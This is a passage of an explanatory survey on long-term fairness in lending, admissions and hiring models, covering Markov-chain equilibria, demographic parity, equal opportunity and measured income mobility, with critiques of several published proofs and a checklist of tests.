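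The sudden change at one half causes this. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* proves that at least one equilibrium exists if the bank's cut-offs change continuously with the qualified shares of the two groups and all the transition probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. It also gives conditions under which there is only one. These limit how fast the ratio (1 − r)/u can change, since this ratio determines the equilibrium through q* = 1/(1 + (1 − r)/u). If acceptance helps people qualify, the ratio for each group must change by less than one unit per unit change in either group's qualified share. If acceptance discourages them, the limit applies only to changes in the other group's share. Both conditions hold when decisions have little effect on who is qualified later, but they may fail when the effect is large.

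Even a system with a single equilibrium may never reach it. The same paper reports simulations based on COMPAS, a data set on reoffending among defendants in the United States. The dynamics were invented, and the policy was to incarcerate people whose predicted risk was high. Where incarceration made everyone less likely to reoffend, the reoffending rate oscillated for 29 per cent of the 125 sets of transition probabilities tried. High rates led to more incarceration, which lowered the rates, which led to less incarceration, and the rates rose again. Where incarceration made everyone more likely to reoffend, the simulations produced no oscillation.

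An equilibrium is locally stable if the system returns to it after any small disturbance. For one group, this holds if the slope of the map at the equilibrium is between −1 and 1. For two groups that affect each other, it holds if all eigenvalues of the map's Jacobian at the equilibrium are smaller than 1 in absolute value. The Jacobian is the table of slopes of each group's next value with respect to each group's present value. A stronger condition guarantees that every start leads to the same equilibrium. Each round must multiply the distance between any two states by at most some fixed number below 1.

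A bank that reacts to changes in the groups can still reach an equilibrium. The earlier bank, which made 770 loans to each group in every round, lent to a smaller share of low scorers when a group had more high scorers. If the advantaged group had H high scorers in one round, it had 385 + 0.45 · H in the next. This is a linear function of H, and applying it repeatedly brings the number to 700 from any starting point at which the bank can lend this way.

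#### A stable equilibrium that excludes one group

In *Dynamic fairness* (2019), Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues show how extreme the alternatives can be. Their model has a fixed number of places, which go to the highest scorers in the whole population. These people are also, by assumption, the only ones who would succeed, so the institution makes no mistakes. Scores in each group follow an exponential distribution, with many low values and a thin tail of high ones, and the mean determines the whole distribution. In the worked example, a group's mean score μ changes according to

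μ_{t+1} = 0.5 · μ_t + 5 · A_t,

where A_t is the group's acceptance rate. There are 50 places, 100 people in the disadvantaged group and 200 in the advantaged one.

Suppose the disadvantaged group's mean is zero. None of its members get a place, so its mean stays at zero. The other group fills all 50 places, an acceptance rate of 0.25, and its mean settles at 2.5. This equilibrium is stable because a slight rise in the disadvantaged group's mean still brings almost nobody up to the cut-off, and the gain shrinks by about half each round.

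The model also has an unstable equilibrium at which both means are 5/3 and one sixth of each group is accepted. The paper's stability formula implies that a small gap between the means near this point grows by about 40 per cent per round, because a slightly higher mean puts noticeably more people above a cut-off in the tail. The group with the higher mean eventually gets every place.

Demographic parity removes the reaction by fixing the acceptance rate at one sixth for both groups, whatever their scores. The map is then a straight line for each group, and both means settle at 5/3. This result depends on both groups gaining equally from acceptance, as they do in the model. The researchers say their model is not necessarily realistic and shows only that such cases can exist.

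### The assumptions behind the model

Creager and colleagues recommend drawing a model as a causal diagram, with arrows from each quantity to those it directly influences, so that people without technical training can question its assumptions. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that one quantity does not directly influence another. Five of these assumptions matter most for applying the convergence theorem to groups.

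#### The dynamics do not change

Rateike and colleagues assume that the effect of a decision on a person's score, and the chance of repayment at each score, stay the same over time. If a recession reduces r from 0.9 to 0.8 in the two-state model, the equilibrium falls from 0.667 to 0.5, and the share in a group that had settled at the old equilibrium starts to fall. If good and bad years alternate, the share eventually alternates between about 0.59 and 0.55 without settling at either year's equilibrium.

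Rateike and colleagues defend the assumption that transition probabilities stay constant for limited periods, provided the system converges quickly enough. An example is when a fixed bureaucratic rule governs how scores change. If the probabilities change, the policy maker has to calculate a new policy. Estimating them requires data that follow people over time, and few such data sets exist for research on fairness. Experts can supply the dynamics instead, but Rateike and colleagues warn that this may lead to confirmation bias.

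#### Only the present state matters

Two people with the same score may have different prospects if one has held it for ten years and the other has just reached it. Suppose people who have just qualified stay qualified with probability 0.7, those who have been qualified for longer stay qualified with probability 0.95, and u is still 0.2. If 60 per cent of each group is qualified, but the qualified people are all established in one group and all new in the other, then neither group is at equilibrium, and their qualified shares in the next round will be 65 and 50 per cent respectively.

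Adding the missing history to the state fixes this. With three states (unqualified, newly qualified and established), the example is a Markov chain again, and it settles at 25, 5 and 70 per cent. However, there are now more probabilities to estimate from the same data. The criterion also becomes stricter if it has to hold for all three states, not just for the qualified share.

#### Groups keep their members and their sizes

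Nobody in the two-state model enters or leaves. A steady turnover does little harm. If a share d of the group leaves at random in each round, and newcomers take their places, of whom a share e is qualified, then

q_{t+1} = (1 − d) · (u + (r − u) · q_t) + d · e.

This is still a straight line. If turnover is 10 per cent and 30 per cent of newcomers are qualified, the equilibrium falls from 0.667 to 0.568. Even when all applicants are new each year, as in Mouzannar and colleagues' admissions example, the modeller has to specify who the newcomers are.

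The greater danger is that decisions influence who leaves. Suppose a group has 600 high scorers and 300 low scorers, and half of the low scorers leave after being refused. The share of high scorers among those who remain rises from 67 to 80 per cent, although nobody's score has improved. An institution that measures only its current applicants could mistake this rise for an improvement in scores.

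Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, model departures directly. If N_t is the number of people from a group in the system, ρ_t the share who stay for the next round and β the number of newcomers per round, then

N_{t+1} = ρ_t · N_t + β.

If β people join a group each round and a constant fraction ρ of its members stay, the group settles at β/(1 − ρ) members. For example, if 100 people join each of two groups per round, and 90 per cent of one group stay but only 80 per cent of the other, the groups settle at 1,000 and 500 members.

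In their model, retention also depends on decisions. The institution chooses the rule with the fewest errors overall, so the larger group has more influence on it. People leave when the rule makes too many errors about their group. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the group with the higher retention rate at the start takes up a growing share of the system, while its retention rate rises and the other group's falls. They show that this can happen when both groups face the same cut-off, when the institution satisfies demographic parity, and when it satisfies a version of equal opportunity based on unqualified people. Requiring equal error rates prevents it, because errors drive people away in this model. If refusals or something else drove them away, the institution would have to equalise that instead.

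Zhang and colleagues warn that a group may disappear entirely. In their equation, constant arrivals keep each group at at least β members, so a group can become a very small share of the population but cannot disappear. In some of their simulations with synthetic data, one group came to dominate even though more people from the other group joined in each round.

Overall accuracy might not reveal the problem. Creager and colleagues discuss a similar model by Hashimoto and others, in which people leave when a classifier misjudges them. Average accuracy can improve as a minority shrinks, because the group the classifier serves badly has less weight in the average.

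#### The groups do not affect each other

Rateike and colleagues apply the convergence theorem to each group separately. This is valid if one group's features do not affect the other group's chances. The assumption fails when the groups compete for a fixed number of places, as in *Dynamic fairness*, or when a policy sets one group's cut-off by reference to the other's.

Pokharel and colleagues add help between members of a group to their model of college admissions. There are places for 30 per cent of the population, and 90 per cent of those admitted become high achievers. Without this help, both groups settle on average at 27 per cent high achievers. They then give a small extra chance, ε, of becoming high achievers to rejected members of whichever group is ahead, for instance through contacts with successful people.

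Any positive ε produces a lasting gap. At ε = 0.15, the leading group settles at 60 per cent high achievers and the other at zero. The groups start out identical, so chance decides which one leads. Checking either group alone would miss the gap, because each group's transition probabilities depend on whether it is ahead. A second simulation, which used a continuous scale of ability instead of two types, also produced a lasting advantage for one group.

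#### There is only one decision-maker

An applicant whom one bank refuses may borrow from another. Refused applicants will then appear, in the first bank's records, to improve by themselves at some rate u. If the second bank closes, u falls and the equilibrium moves, even though the first bank has changed nothing.

*Fairness under Competition* (2025) examines whether a market of several lenders is fair if each lender uses a fair algorithm. It may not be. Suppose two banks each approve half of the qualified people in both groups, so each satisfies equal opportunity. In one group, the banks' decisions are independent, and 75 per cent of qualified people get at least one offer. In the other, both banks rely on the same credit file and approve the same people, so only 50 per cent do. If loans raise scores, the two groups' scores will change differently even though each bank treats the groups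 alike.

In *humancompatible.interconnect*, Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues (2025) present a software toolkit for modelling several connected AI systems, such as the two sides of a ride-hailing market. They stress that long-run averages for the combined system are not guaranteed to exist, and that its designers have to show that they do before making any claim about long-run fairness.

### A checklist of tests

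1. **List what the decisions can change.** Define the state, the groups, the length of a round and the policy, including any rule for revising it. Note which other institutions make similar decisions about the same people.

2. **Test for memory.** Take people who have the same score now but had different scores in the previous round, and compare their next moves. If these differ by more than chance would explain, add history to the state.

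3. **Test for drift.** Estimate each group's transition probabilities from one period and use them to predict the feature distribution in a later one, under the same policy. A poor prediction means that the dynamics have changed or that something is missing from the model.

4. **Count arrivals and departures.** Record the features of people who join and leave, by group. Repeat the analysis with everyone who was present at the start, including those who have stopped applying.

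5. **Look for dependence on the distribution.** Check whether a person's chances change when the group's distribution changes, or the other group's. If they do not, test each group's transition matrix for irreducibility and aperiodicity. One test covers both conditions: some power of the matrix must have no zero entries.

6. **If the chances do depend on it, treat both groups as one system.** Run the model from many starting points, including ones where the usual order of the groups is reversed, and test the stability of each equilibrium. The toolkit of Nazarov and colleagues can estimate how much each round shrinks the average distance between two starts. An estimate below 1 is evidence of a single long-run distribution, not proof, since the simulations cover only some of the possible starts. The researchers also warn that yes-or-no decisions often violate the continuity assumptions behind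 this test.

7. **Allow for the time to convergence.** In a fixed Markov chain, this depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix in absolute value, which plays the part of r − u. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), which concerns the monitoring of systems in use, requires a known limit on this time so that the monitor doesn't reach a verdict too early.

8. **Separate movement from chance.** If people move independently, a group of 900 with an equilibrium share of 0.667 will typically stray from it by about 1.6 percentage points, and a group of 100 by nearly 5. Changes of that size are compatible with equilibrium, but a steady trend in one direction over many rounds is not.

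## Checking whether the groups settle at the same place

A system can pass every test on the checklist while its two groups settle at different levels. In the two-state model, the groups settle at the same level if, for example, r = 0.9 and u = 0.2 in both. Suppose 60 per cent of the advantaged group and 30 per cent of the disadvantaged group are qualified at the start. Each round multiplies the gap by r − u, or 0.7, so it falls from 30 percentage points to 21, then to 14.7, and is less than one point after ten rounds. Both groups settle at 66.7 per cent.

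If u is only 0.1 in the disadvantaged group, that group settles at 0.1/0.2, or 50 per cent, leaving a permanent gap of nearly 17 points. Even if both groups began at 66.7 per cent, the disadvantaged group would drop to 63.3 per cent in the next round and continue down to 50.

### The condition for parity

Rearranging the formula for the equilibrium share, q* = u / (1 − r + u), gives

q* / (1 − q*) = u / (1 − r).

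The ratio u / (1 − r) is therefore the number of qualified people for each unqualified one. Two groups settle at the same share if, and only if,

u_a / (1 − r_a) = u_b / (1 − r_b).

In the example, the ratio is 2 for the advantaged group and 1 for the disadvantaged group.

The groups can meet this condition without having the same dynamics. A group with r = 0.95 and u = 0.1 also has a ratio of 2 and settles at 66.7 per cent. Its unqualified members are half as likely to become qualified as those of a group with r = 0.9 and u = 0.2, but its qualified members are also half as likely to lose their qualification. It therefore approaches equilibrium more slowly, and a temporary gap can open between the groups. If both start at 30 per cent, the gap grows to 10 points after four rounds and then shrinks. With more than two scores, no single ratio is enough, so the user has to calculate each group's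 stationary distribution and compare them at every score.

An institution can change the ratio, within limits, by accepting more or fewer people. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* proves that separate cut-offs can bring two groups to any share that lies within both groups' limits, provided acceptance either helps everyone qualify or discourages everyone. If the two ranges do not overlap, no cut-offs can produce parity. In one case from the paper's lending simulation, with invented probabilities, the share of Black borrowers who would repay settles at 11 per cent if the bank refuses everyone and 67 per cent if it accepts everyone. For white borrowers the limits are 42 and 82 per cent. The bank could therefore equalise the groups anywhere from 42 to 67 per cent, but not at 80. (The ranges in the printed formula are for (1 − r)/u, although the proposition treats them as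 ranges for the share itself.)

### When both groups respond in the same way

Mouzannar and colleagues assume that both groups have the same dynamics and that the institution can see who is qualified. In their model, r and u depend only on what fraction of a person's own group is qualified and accepted, and what fraction is unqualified and accepted.

Without a fairness rule, the institution accepts everyone who is qualified and nobody else. Each group's qualified share in the next round then depends only on its share in this round, through a map that is the same for both groups. Selection equalises the groups from every starting point if and only if the map has a single equilibrium and every starting point leads to it. The condition is necessary because a continuous map from shares to shares always has at least one equilibrium, and a group that starts there stays there, so the other group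 has to reach it from wherever it starts.

Demographic parity changes the policy to equalise the groups' selection rates, either by rejecting some qualified members of the advantaged group (under-acceptance) or by accepting some unqualified members of the disadvantaged group (over-acceptance). Which is more profitable depends on the sizes of the groups and the gain or loss from each decision. If accepting a qualified person brings a gain of 1 and accepting an unqualified person brings a loss of 4, over-acceptance is more profitable only if the advantaged group makes up more than 80 per cent of the population.

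#### Under-acceptance

Under-acceptance gives both groups the same selection rates and therefore the same r and u, so each round multiplies the gap by r − u. Groups that would have equalised without the rule still do, but the institution earns no more in any round and usually earns less. The disadvantaged group changes as it would have without the rule, and the advantaged group moves towards it.

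#### Over-acceptance

Over-acceptance can prevent an equality that would have arisen without any rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that r = 0.9 and u = 0.2, but u falls by 0.6 percentage points for every percent of a group's members who are unqualified but accepted. Something like this could happen if students admitted to courses beyond their level gave up, as the much-disputed "mismatch hypothesis" holds.

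The qualified share of the advantaged group is at its equilibrium of 66.7 per cent, while that of the disadvantaged group is at 40. Without the rule, the disadvantaged group's share would rise to 48 per cent in the next round and eventually to 66.7. With the rule, the institution has to accept unqualified people amounting to 26.7 per cent of the disadvantaged group, which reduces u to 0.04. The group's qualified share falls to 38.4 per cent, so the gap widens and the institution has to accept even more unqualified people in the next round. The share eventually falls towards zero. If the disadvantaged group had started above 50 per cent, the gap would have closed.

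Where over-acceptance closes the gap, it can also raise the institution's total profit, because more people become qualified. The profit formula in Mouzannar and colleagues' proof implies a simple test, which compares the sum of the gap over all rounds with and without the rule. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, over-acceptance raises total profit only if the sum with the rule is less than a fifth of the sum without it. Their theorem states the condition in terms of upper limits on how much of the gap remains after each round, so it is reliable only if the gap actually closes at the speeds those limits imply.

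#### Which level the groups reach

The two forms of demographic parity, under-acceptance and over-acceptance, differ most when the map has several equilibria. In the earlier example, a bank lent freely to a group only when at least half of its members were qualified. A group that started at 55 per cent qualified settled at 66.7 per cent, and one that started at 45 per cent settled at 20 per cent. If the same probabilities instead depend on whether the bank accepts at least half of the group, the results without a parity rule are the same, because the bank accepts exactly those who are qualified. Under-acceptance lowers the first group's selection rate to 45 per cent, so both groups settle at 20 per cent qualified. Over-acceptance raises the second group's selection rate to 55 per cent, so both settle at 66.7 per cent.

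Mouzannar and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that qualified people are always at least as likely as unqualified people to be qualified in the next round. Under-acceptance then equalises the groups from almost every starting point, at the level the disadvantaged group would have reached on its own. Over-acceptance may not equalise them, but if it does, they settle at the level the advantaged group would have reached on its own. Both outcomes satisfy the criterion, although the first may leave the advantaged group worse off and nobody better off.

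The proofs about these levels treat time as continuous, which prevents sudden jumps and means that two groups with the same dynamics can never change places. To show that real populations change gradually, Mouzannar and colleagues cite the share of Americans aged 25 and over with a bachelor's degree, which rose from 13 to 32 per cent for men and from 8 to 33 per cent for women between 1967 and 2015. The change was gradual, but women overtook men, which the continuous-time model rules out.

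### When features follow a Beta distribution

*Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (Williams and Kolter, 2019) replaces the two states with a continuous scale. Each person has a probability of repaying a loan, and the probabilities within a group follow a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and is determined here by its mean, μ, and a shape parameter, c. The paper keeps c constant and equal for both groups, so if their means are equal, their whole distributions are too.

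The mean changes according to

μ_{t+1} = β · p · μ_acc + ν · (1 − p),

where p is the share of the group that gets a loan and μ_acc is the mean repayment probability of those borrowers. The number β, at most 1, allows for the harm done by defaults, and ν is the level towards which refusal moves people. With β = 0.99 and ν = 0.2, a bank that lends to 60 per cent of a group, with a mean of 0.9 among the borrowers, leaves the group with a mean of about 0.61.

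Oddly, under this update, loans never raise the borrowers' average, while refusal raises the average of anyone whose chance of repaying is below ν. The fixed cut-off that produces the highest long-run mean is therefore ν/β, or about 0.2, which excludes only the people whom refusal would help. Williams and Kolter say they do not claim the model fits any particular data set.

If the bank never changes its cut-off, both groups have the same equilibrium. Williams and Kolter prove that an equilibrium exists for each cut-off, but they checked only numerically, over a grid of parameter values, that it is unique. A bank that maximises immediate profit uses a single fixed cut-off, 1/(1 + R), where R is the interest rate, so it equalises the groups even though it doesn't aim to.

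#### The split between groups

A bank that plans ahead may lend to one group at a loss for a while because it expects to recover the money once the group's mean has risen. It won't do this for a group that is too far behind for it to recover the money in time. In Williams and Kolter's example, c = 1.6, ν = 0.2, β = 0.99 and R = 0.25, and the bank values each round's profit at 60 per cent of the previous round's. Groups that start with a mean of 0.76 or more end at 0.976, and all others end at 0.617.

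The higher figure cannot follow from those parameters. The most favourable case is a group in which everyone is either certain to repay or certain to default, and the bank lends only to those who will repay. The update then becomes the two-state model with r = 0.99 and u = 0.2, which settles at 0.2/0.21, or 0.952. Any other distribution settles lower. A corrected calculation might still show a split, but the published numbers do not indicate its size.

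#### Does a fairness rule guarantee convergence?

Williams and Kolter then restrict the bank to policies under which the group with the lower mean never faces a higher cut-off. In their model, these include demographic parity, equal opportunity and a single cut-off for everyone. They conclude that every such policy makes the groups converge, as long as the interest rate R is no greater than β/ν − 1. In the example that limit is 395 per cent, so it has little practical effect.

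The proof compares the equilibria for the two cut-offs. The group with the lower mean faces the lower cut-off, which has the higher equilibrium. Its mean therefore moves toward a higher point than the other group's, and Williams and Kolter infer that the two means "must intersect". This would be true if the means changed continuously, but the model updates them in separate rounds. Groups with means of 0.5 and 0.6 could swap values every round, so that the lower mean always rises and the higher one always falls, but the two never meet. The cut-offs also change from round to round, which changes the equilibria that the means move toward.

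For demographic parity, a different argument fixes the proof. Both groups have the same p, so refused applicants contribute the same amount, ν · (1 − p), to each group's next mean. If we pair the members of the two groups by rank, each member of the group with the higher mean has at least as high a chance of repaying as their counterpart, because the groups have the same shape parameter. The next gap is β times the part of the present gap that lies among the borrowers, so it cannot be negative or exceed β times the present gap. The groups therefore never overtake each other, and with β = 0.99 the gap shrinks by at least 1 per cent per round. At that minimum rate, it would take 69 rounds to halve.

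The argument does not apply under equal opportunity, because the groups' overall selection rates can then differ and the contributions of refused applicants no longer cancel. Convergence may well still hold, but the published proof does not establish it. For a single fixed cut-off, the result depends on the numerical check that each cut-off has only one equilibrium.

#### Errors about one group

Williams and Kolter also consider a bank that misjudges applicants. A parameter α measures how much of the bank's choice is effectively random, from 0 for perfect information to 1 for a lottery. They conclude that the groups still converge if α is the same for both, though their argument has the same weakness as before. They also conclude that the groups never converge if α differs, except in special cases such as a bank that lends to everyone or to nobody.

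The second result, that the groups cannot settle at the same mean, is easier to trust. If they did reach the same mean, all the policies in the family would give them the same cut-off, and the bank would lend to equal shares of both. But it would choose worse borrowers in the group it understands less well, so after one round that group's mean would be lower than the other's. This matters in practice because lenders often have less data on minority groups.

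#### A simulation with real credit scores

Williams and Kolter simulated their own dynamics using 301,526 TransUnion credit scores, with Beta distributions fitted to the repayment rates of Black and non-Hispanic white borrowers. They set R at 0.21 and assumed that the bank made no errors. Without a fairness rule, the white group's mean rose considerably while the Black group's stagnated. Equal opportunity improved both groups. A single cut-off equalised the two groups but left both worse off than under any other policy tested.

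Under demographic parity, the white group's mean fell at first, then both groups' means rose together to a level above the white group's starting point. A one-round test like the one Liu and colleagues proposed would have counted the initial fall as harm. The simulation shows that such harm can be temporary. However, only the starting distributions came from data, and the later rise depends entirely on the invented dynamics.

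### When the groups differ

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* drops the assumption that the groups are alike. Qualified people in one group may score differently from those in another, and the groups may respond differently to the same decision. The bank cannot see who is qualified, and in each round it chooses the most profitable cut-offs that its fairness rule allows. The comparisons below assume a unique equilibrium.

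A fairness rule moves the two cut-offs in opposite directions. If a bank gains 1 when a loan is repaid and loses 4 when it isn't, then without a rule it sets each group's cut-off where applicants have an 80 per cent chance of repaying. Under demographic parity, the chances of repayment at the two cut-offs have to average 80 per cent, weighted by group size. If the disadvantaged group makes up 12 per cent of applicants and its cut-off drops to the point where half would repay, the other group's cut-off rises only to the point where 84 per cent would.

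#### Same scores, different responses

Suppose first that qualification has the same relation to scores in both groups, but the groups respond differently to decisions. Without a fairness rule, the disadvantaged group (here, the one with fewer qualified members at equilibrium) faces a higher cut-off than the other group. Equal opportunity gives both groups the same cut-off, and demographic parity gives the disadvantaged group a lower one.

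Both rules narrow the gap if acceptance helps people qualify, but widen it if acceptance mainly weakens their motivation, because the rules give more acceptances to the group that is already behind. Neither rule changes which group is ahead. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* illustrates this with nine randomly generated sets of probabilities for each case. In one set where acceptance discouraged people, the gap was 18.5 percentage points without a rule, 21.1 under equal opportunity and 28 under demographic parity. In one where acceptance helped, the corresponding gaps were 61.3, 48.7 and 36.1. The reduction was sometimes negligible, as in another set where demographic parity lowered the gap from 18.2 points to 17.7.

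#### Different scores, same responses

Now suppose that the groups respond alike and their qualified members have the same scores, but unqualified members tend to score lower in the disadvantaged group than in the other. The bank then mistakenly accepts fewer unqualified people from the disadvantaged group. If acceptance helps people qualify, this greater accuracy holds the group back, because its unqualified members get fewer chances to improve.

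If the gain from a good loan is large enough compared with the loss from a bad one, equal opportunity always narrows this gap without reversing it. Demographic parity can narrow the gap or reverse it. In nine simulated cases, it reversed the gap five times, by at most 0.06 percentage points. It left a gap of less than 0.2 points in every case, including one where the gap was 26.4 points without a rule and 17.4 under equal opportunity. That demographic parity can reverse the gap therefore seems a weak reason to reject it under these conditions.

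#### Equality that depends on differences cancelling out

Groups that differ in both respects can also settle at the same share without a fairness rule, if the differences cancel out. The paper proves that imposing equal opportunity or demographic parity then makes the shares unequal. Each rule raises one group's cut-off and lowers the other's, which moves the ratio u/(1 − r) in opposite directions for the two groups. If scores have the same relation to qualification in both groups, the shares stay equal under either rule.

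#### The lending simulation

The paper's lending simulation starts from credit-score data in which 34 per cent of Black borrowers and 76 per cent of white borrowers would repay. The researchers chose the transition probabilities themselves and considered only cases where getting a loan helps the borrower. When both groups had the same transition probabilities, demographic parity generally led to nearly equal shares of borrowers who would repay. Equal opportunity did so less reliably. If rejected borrowers who could have repaid were unlikely to stay able to, the gap between the groups grew as loans became more beneficial to unqualified borrowers.

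When the researchers gave Black borrowers lower transition probabilities, the inequality increased. They warn that these probabilities are extremely hard to measure and that small changes in them can sometimes reverse a conclusion. A bank trying to reduce inequality could therefore choose a rule that increases it if its estimates are poor.

### Why the models disagree

| Model | Are the groups alike? | Result of demographic parity | What decides the result |
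|---|---|---|---|
| Mouzannar and colleagues | Yes, apart from their starting points | Under-acceptance: usually equality, at the lower level. Over-acceptance: equality at the higher level, or a lasting gap | How a group responds when the bank accepts its unqualified members |
| Williams and Kolter | Yes, unless the bank misjudges one group more | Equality if errors are equal, otherwise a lasting gap | Whether equal means lead to equal treatment |
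| *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* | Not necessarily | A narrower, wider or reversed gap | Whether acceptance helps or discourages, and how scores differ |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether groups that are already equal stay equal. In Mouzannar and colleagues' model they do, because they receive the same treatment and respond in the same way, so the only question is whether unequal groups can become equal. In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, two groups with equal qualified shares can have different scores or different responses, so they may become unequal in the next round.

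This suggests a quick check for any model, which starts by looking for a feature distribution that both groups would keep if both already had it. If none exists, the groups cannot settle at parity from any start, and parity would require changing the policy or the dynamics. If one exists, running the model from unequal starts shows whether the groups reach it. A simulation in which the groups differ only in their starting points passes the first step by construction, so if its groups reach parity, that is weak evidence that groups facing different obstacles would too.

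Most of the remaining disagreement comes from how the models treat the effect of acceptance. Williams and Kolter's update rule assumes one response to acceptance, whereas in the other two models acceptance can help or harm. Before relying on any of these theorems, a bank would need to know what happens to borrowers near its cut-off after they get a loan, and to similar people after it refuses them.

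### A calculation from measured mobility

Researchers have rarely calculated an equilibrium from real transitions. Chetty, Hendren and colleagues (2018), in *Race and Economic Opportunity in the United States*, did so for income. They linked census and tax records for 20 million children born between 1978 and 1983, and ranked the children's household incomes in their thirties from 0 to 100. They ranked the parents in the same way. Within each racial group, the average rank of the children followed nearly a straight line:

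y_{t+1} = k + m · y_t,

where y_t is the parents' mean rank, k is the mean rank of children from the poorest families and m is the slope. The equilibrium is k/(1 − m). This is the two-state model again, with k in place of u and m in place of r − u.

For white children, k was 36.8 and the slope, m, was 0.32. For Black children, m was similar, at 0.28, but their line was lower throughout. Among children whose parents were at the 25th percentile, Black children ranked 12.6 percentiles below white children on average. Chetty and colleagues calculated equilibrium mean ranks of 54.4 for white Americans and 35.2 for Black Americans, a gap of 19.2 percentiles. The children's actual gap was 20.9 percentiles, so on this model the groups were already close to an unequal equilibrium.

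If both groups had shared a line, with a slope of about 0.35, the gap would have shrunk to 35 per cent of its size after one generation and 12 per cent after two. Hispanic Americans came closer to this pattern. Their gap with white Americans was 22 percentiles among the parents and 10 among the children, and was predicted to settle at 6. Chetty and colleagues infer that a temporary cash transfer would not permanently reduce the gap between Black and white Americans unless it also changed mobility. But raising Black children's ranks by 13 percentiles at every level of parental income would reduce the gap to 2.7 percentiles within two generations.

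The results for women show why the choice of feature matters. Black women earned slightly more than white women whose parents had the same household income, but Chetty and colleagues explain that the gap in women's earnings would persist. Black men earned much less than white men from similar families, and Black women were less likely to marry, so Black girls in the next generation would again grow up in poorer households. A model of women's earnings alone would leave out men's earnings and marriage rates, so it could wrongly predict that the gap will disappear.

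These figures are not a direct test of equilibrium parity. They compare mean ranks rather than whole distributions, and the transitions reflect the combined effect of schools, employers, lenders and everything else that influences income, rather than the effect of a single policy.

#### The same gap with a different equilibrium

The prediction also depends on treating each group's line as fixed. Bayer, Charles and Park (2025) argue in *The Long Road to Equality* that much of the difference between the lines comes from "racial capital", their term for the resources of the same-race adults a child is exposed to. They measured it by the average education, earnings and housing wealth of same-race adults in the metropolitan area where the child grew up. Accounting for it removed most of the unexplained gap in household income between Black and white children. Because each generation inherits a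 different level of racial capital, the gap between the lines can shrink. Their model approaches an equilibrium of near equality, but very slowly.

An invented example shows how both accounts can fit one generation of data. Suppose a child's rank rises by 0.3 for each extra point of their parents' rank and by 0.5 for each extra point of their group's average, and the groups are otherwise identical. A gap of 25 points among parents becomes 20 among their children, then 16, and eventually disappears. A researcher who leaves out the group average and fits a line to each group will find that both lines have a slope of 0.3 and are 12.5 points apart. If the researcher treats that difference as permanent, the predicted equilibrium gap is 12.5/0.7, or about 18 points. The children's gap of 20 then seems close to equilibrium, even though it will keep shrinking to zero.

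Data on several generations could help to distinguish slow convergence from a permanent gap. Bayer and colleagues cite an estimate that income per person among Black Americans rose from about 25 per cent of the white level in 1870 to about 65 per cent in 2015, which fits slow convergence better. But laws and institutions also changed greatly over that time, so we cannot tell from the trend where the present dynamics lead.

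Mobility has also changed within a much shorter period. Chetty and others at Opportunity Insights, a research group, studied 57 million children born between 1978 and 1992, using outcomes at age 27. FREOPP's *Bad news on race, class, and social mobility* reports that the gap between Black and white Americans from low-income families shrank by 28 per cent. The newsletter Slow Boring reports that the line for Black children moved up while keeping a similar shape, and that the line for white children became steeper. With a slope of 0.28, raising the line for Black children by one point raises their equilibrium rank by about 1.4 points. An equilibrium calculated for children born around 1980 may therefore be out of date for those born in 1992.

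## Finding a policy that leads to equality

If the groups do not settle at the same level on their own, someone has to choose a policy that gets them there. One approach is to impose a rule for a while and expect equality to last after the rule is lifted, which can work only if the system has more than one equilibrium. Another is to compute a fixed policy under which the groups are equal at equilibrium and keep it in force.

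### A temporary rule at entry

Hu and Chen take the first approach. Workers in their model pass through two labour markets. In the first, employers hire newcomers for skilled jobs and must satisfy demographic parity by hiring the same fraction of each group. Workers later move to a permanent market, where employers hire whomever they like.

Before starting work, each person decides how much to invest in education. Investment costs less for people of higher ability and for members of a group with a better reputation, and it makes a worker more likely to be qualified. Employers in the first market see how much a worker has invested but not whether the worker is qualified. To satisfy the parity rule, they set a separate investment threshold for each group. If reaching the threshold would cost someone more than the skilled wage is worth, that person invests nothing and never gets another chance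 at a skilled job.

Workers who get in choose between high and low effort. High effort makes a good outcome more likely and is easier for qualified workers. Employers in the permanent market ignore group membership and hire people whose record of outcomes suggests consistent effort. Good outcomes raise the group's reputation, and a better reputation makes education cheaper for the next generation, so more of them qualify. Without the parity rule, the same loop can hold a group back, because a single investment threshold shuts out more people from the group with higher education costs, which keeps its reputation low and its costs high.

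Let γ be the share of a group's skilled workers who are qualified. Let F_Q and F_U be the shares of qualified and unqualified workers for whom high effort is not worth its cost. A worker produces a good outcome with probability p_H after high effort. After low effort, the probability is p_Q for a qualified worker and p_U for an unqualified one. The share of the group's skilled workers who produce good outcomes is then

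g = γ · [p_H · (1 − F_Q) + p_Q · F_Q] + (1 − γ) · [p_H · (1 − F_U) + p_U · F_U].

Suppose, using invented figures, that p_H = 0.9, p_Q = 0.5, p_U = 0.3, F_Q = 0.3 and F_U = 0.6. Qualified workers then produce good outcomes 78 per cent of the time and unqualified workers 54 per cent. If 70 per cent of skilled workers in one group and 50 per cent in the other are qualified, the two groups' skilled workers produce good outcomes 70.8 and 66 per cent of the time, so a 20-point gap in qualification leads to a 4.8-point gap in outcomes.

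Hu and Chen state in Theorem 3.1 that, under the parity rule, there is a single stable equilibrium, at which both groups have the same reputation. Their proof tracks the gap between the groups through each step of the feedback loop. The step from qualification to outcomes always shrinks the gap, as in the example. They state that the step from reputation back to qualification never widens it, but give little argument for this. They assume that a better reputation leads to more qualified workers, but they don't limit the size of this effect. In the example, the gap would grow if each point of difference in outcomes led to more than about four points of difference in qualification.

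A shrinking gap also shows only that the reputations become arbitrarily close, not that they ever reach the exact equality stated in the theorem.

#### What the proof needs

- Ability has the same distribution in both groups.
- Group membership affects the cost of education only through the group's reputation, so equal reputations mean equal costs.
- Qualification does not respond too sharply to reputation.
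- Both groups earn the same skilled wage, and effort costs the same for equally able and equally qualified members of either group.
- Employers in the permanent market judge people only by their own records.
- Each worker who leaves is replaced by a newcomer from the same group.

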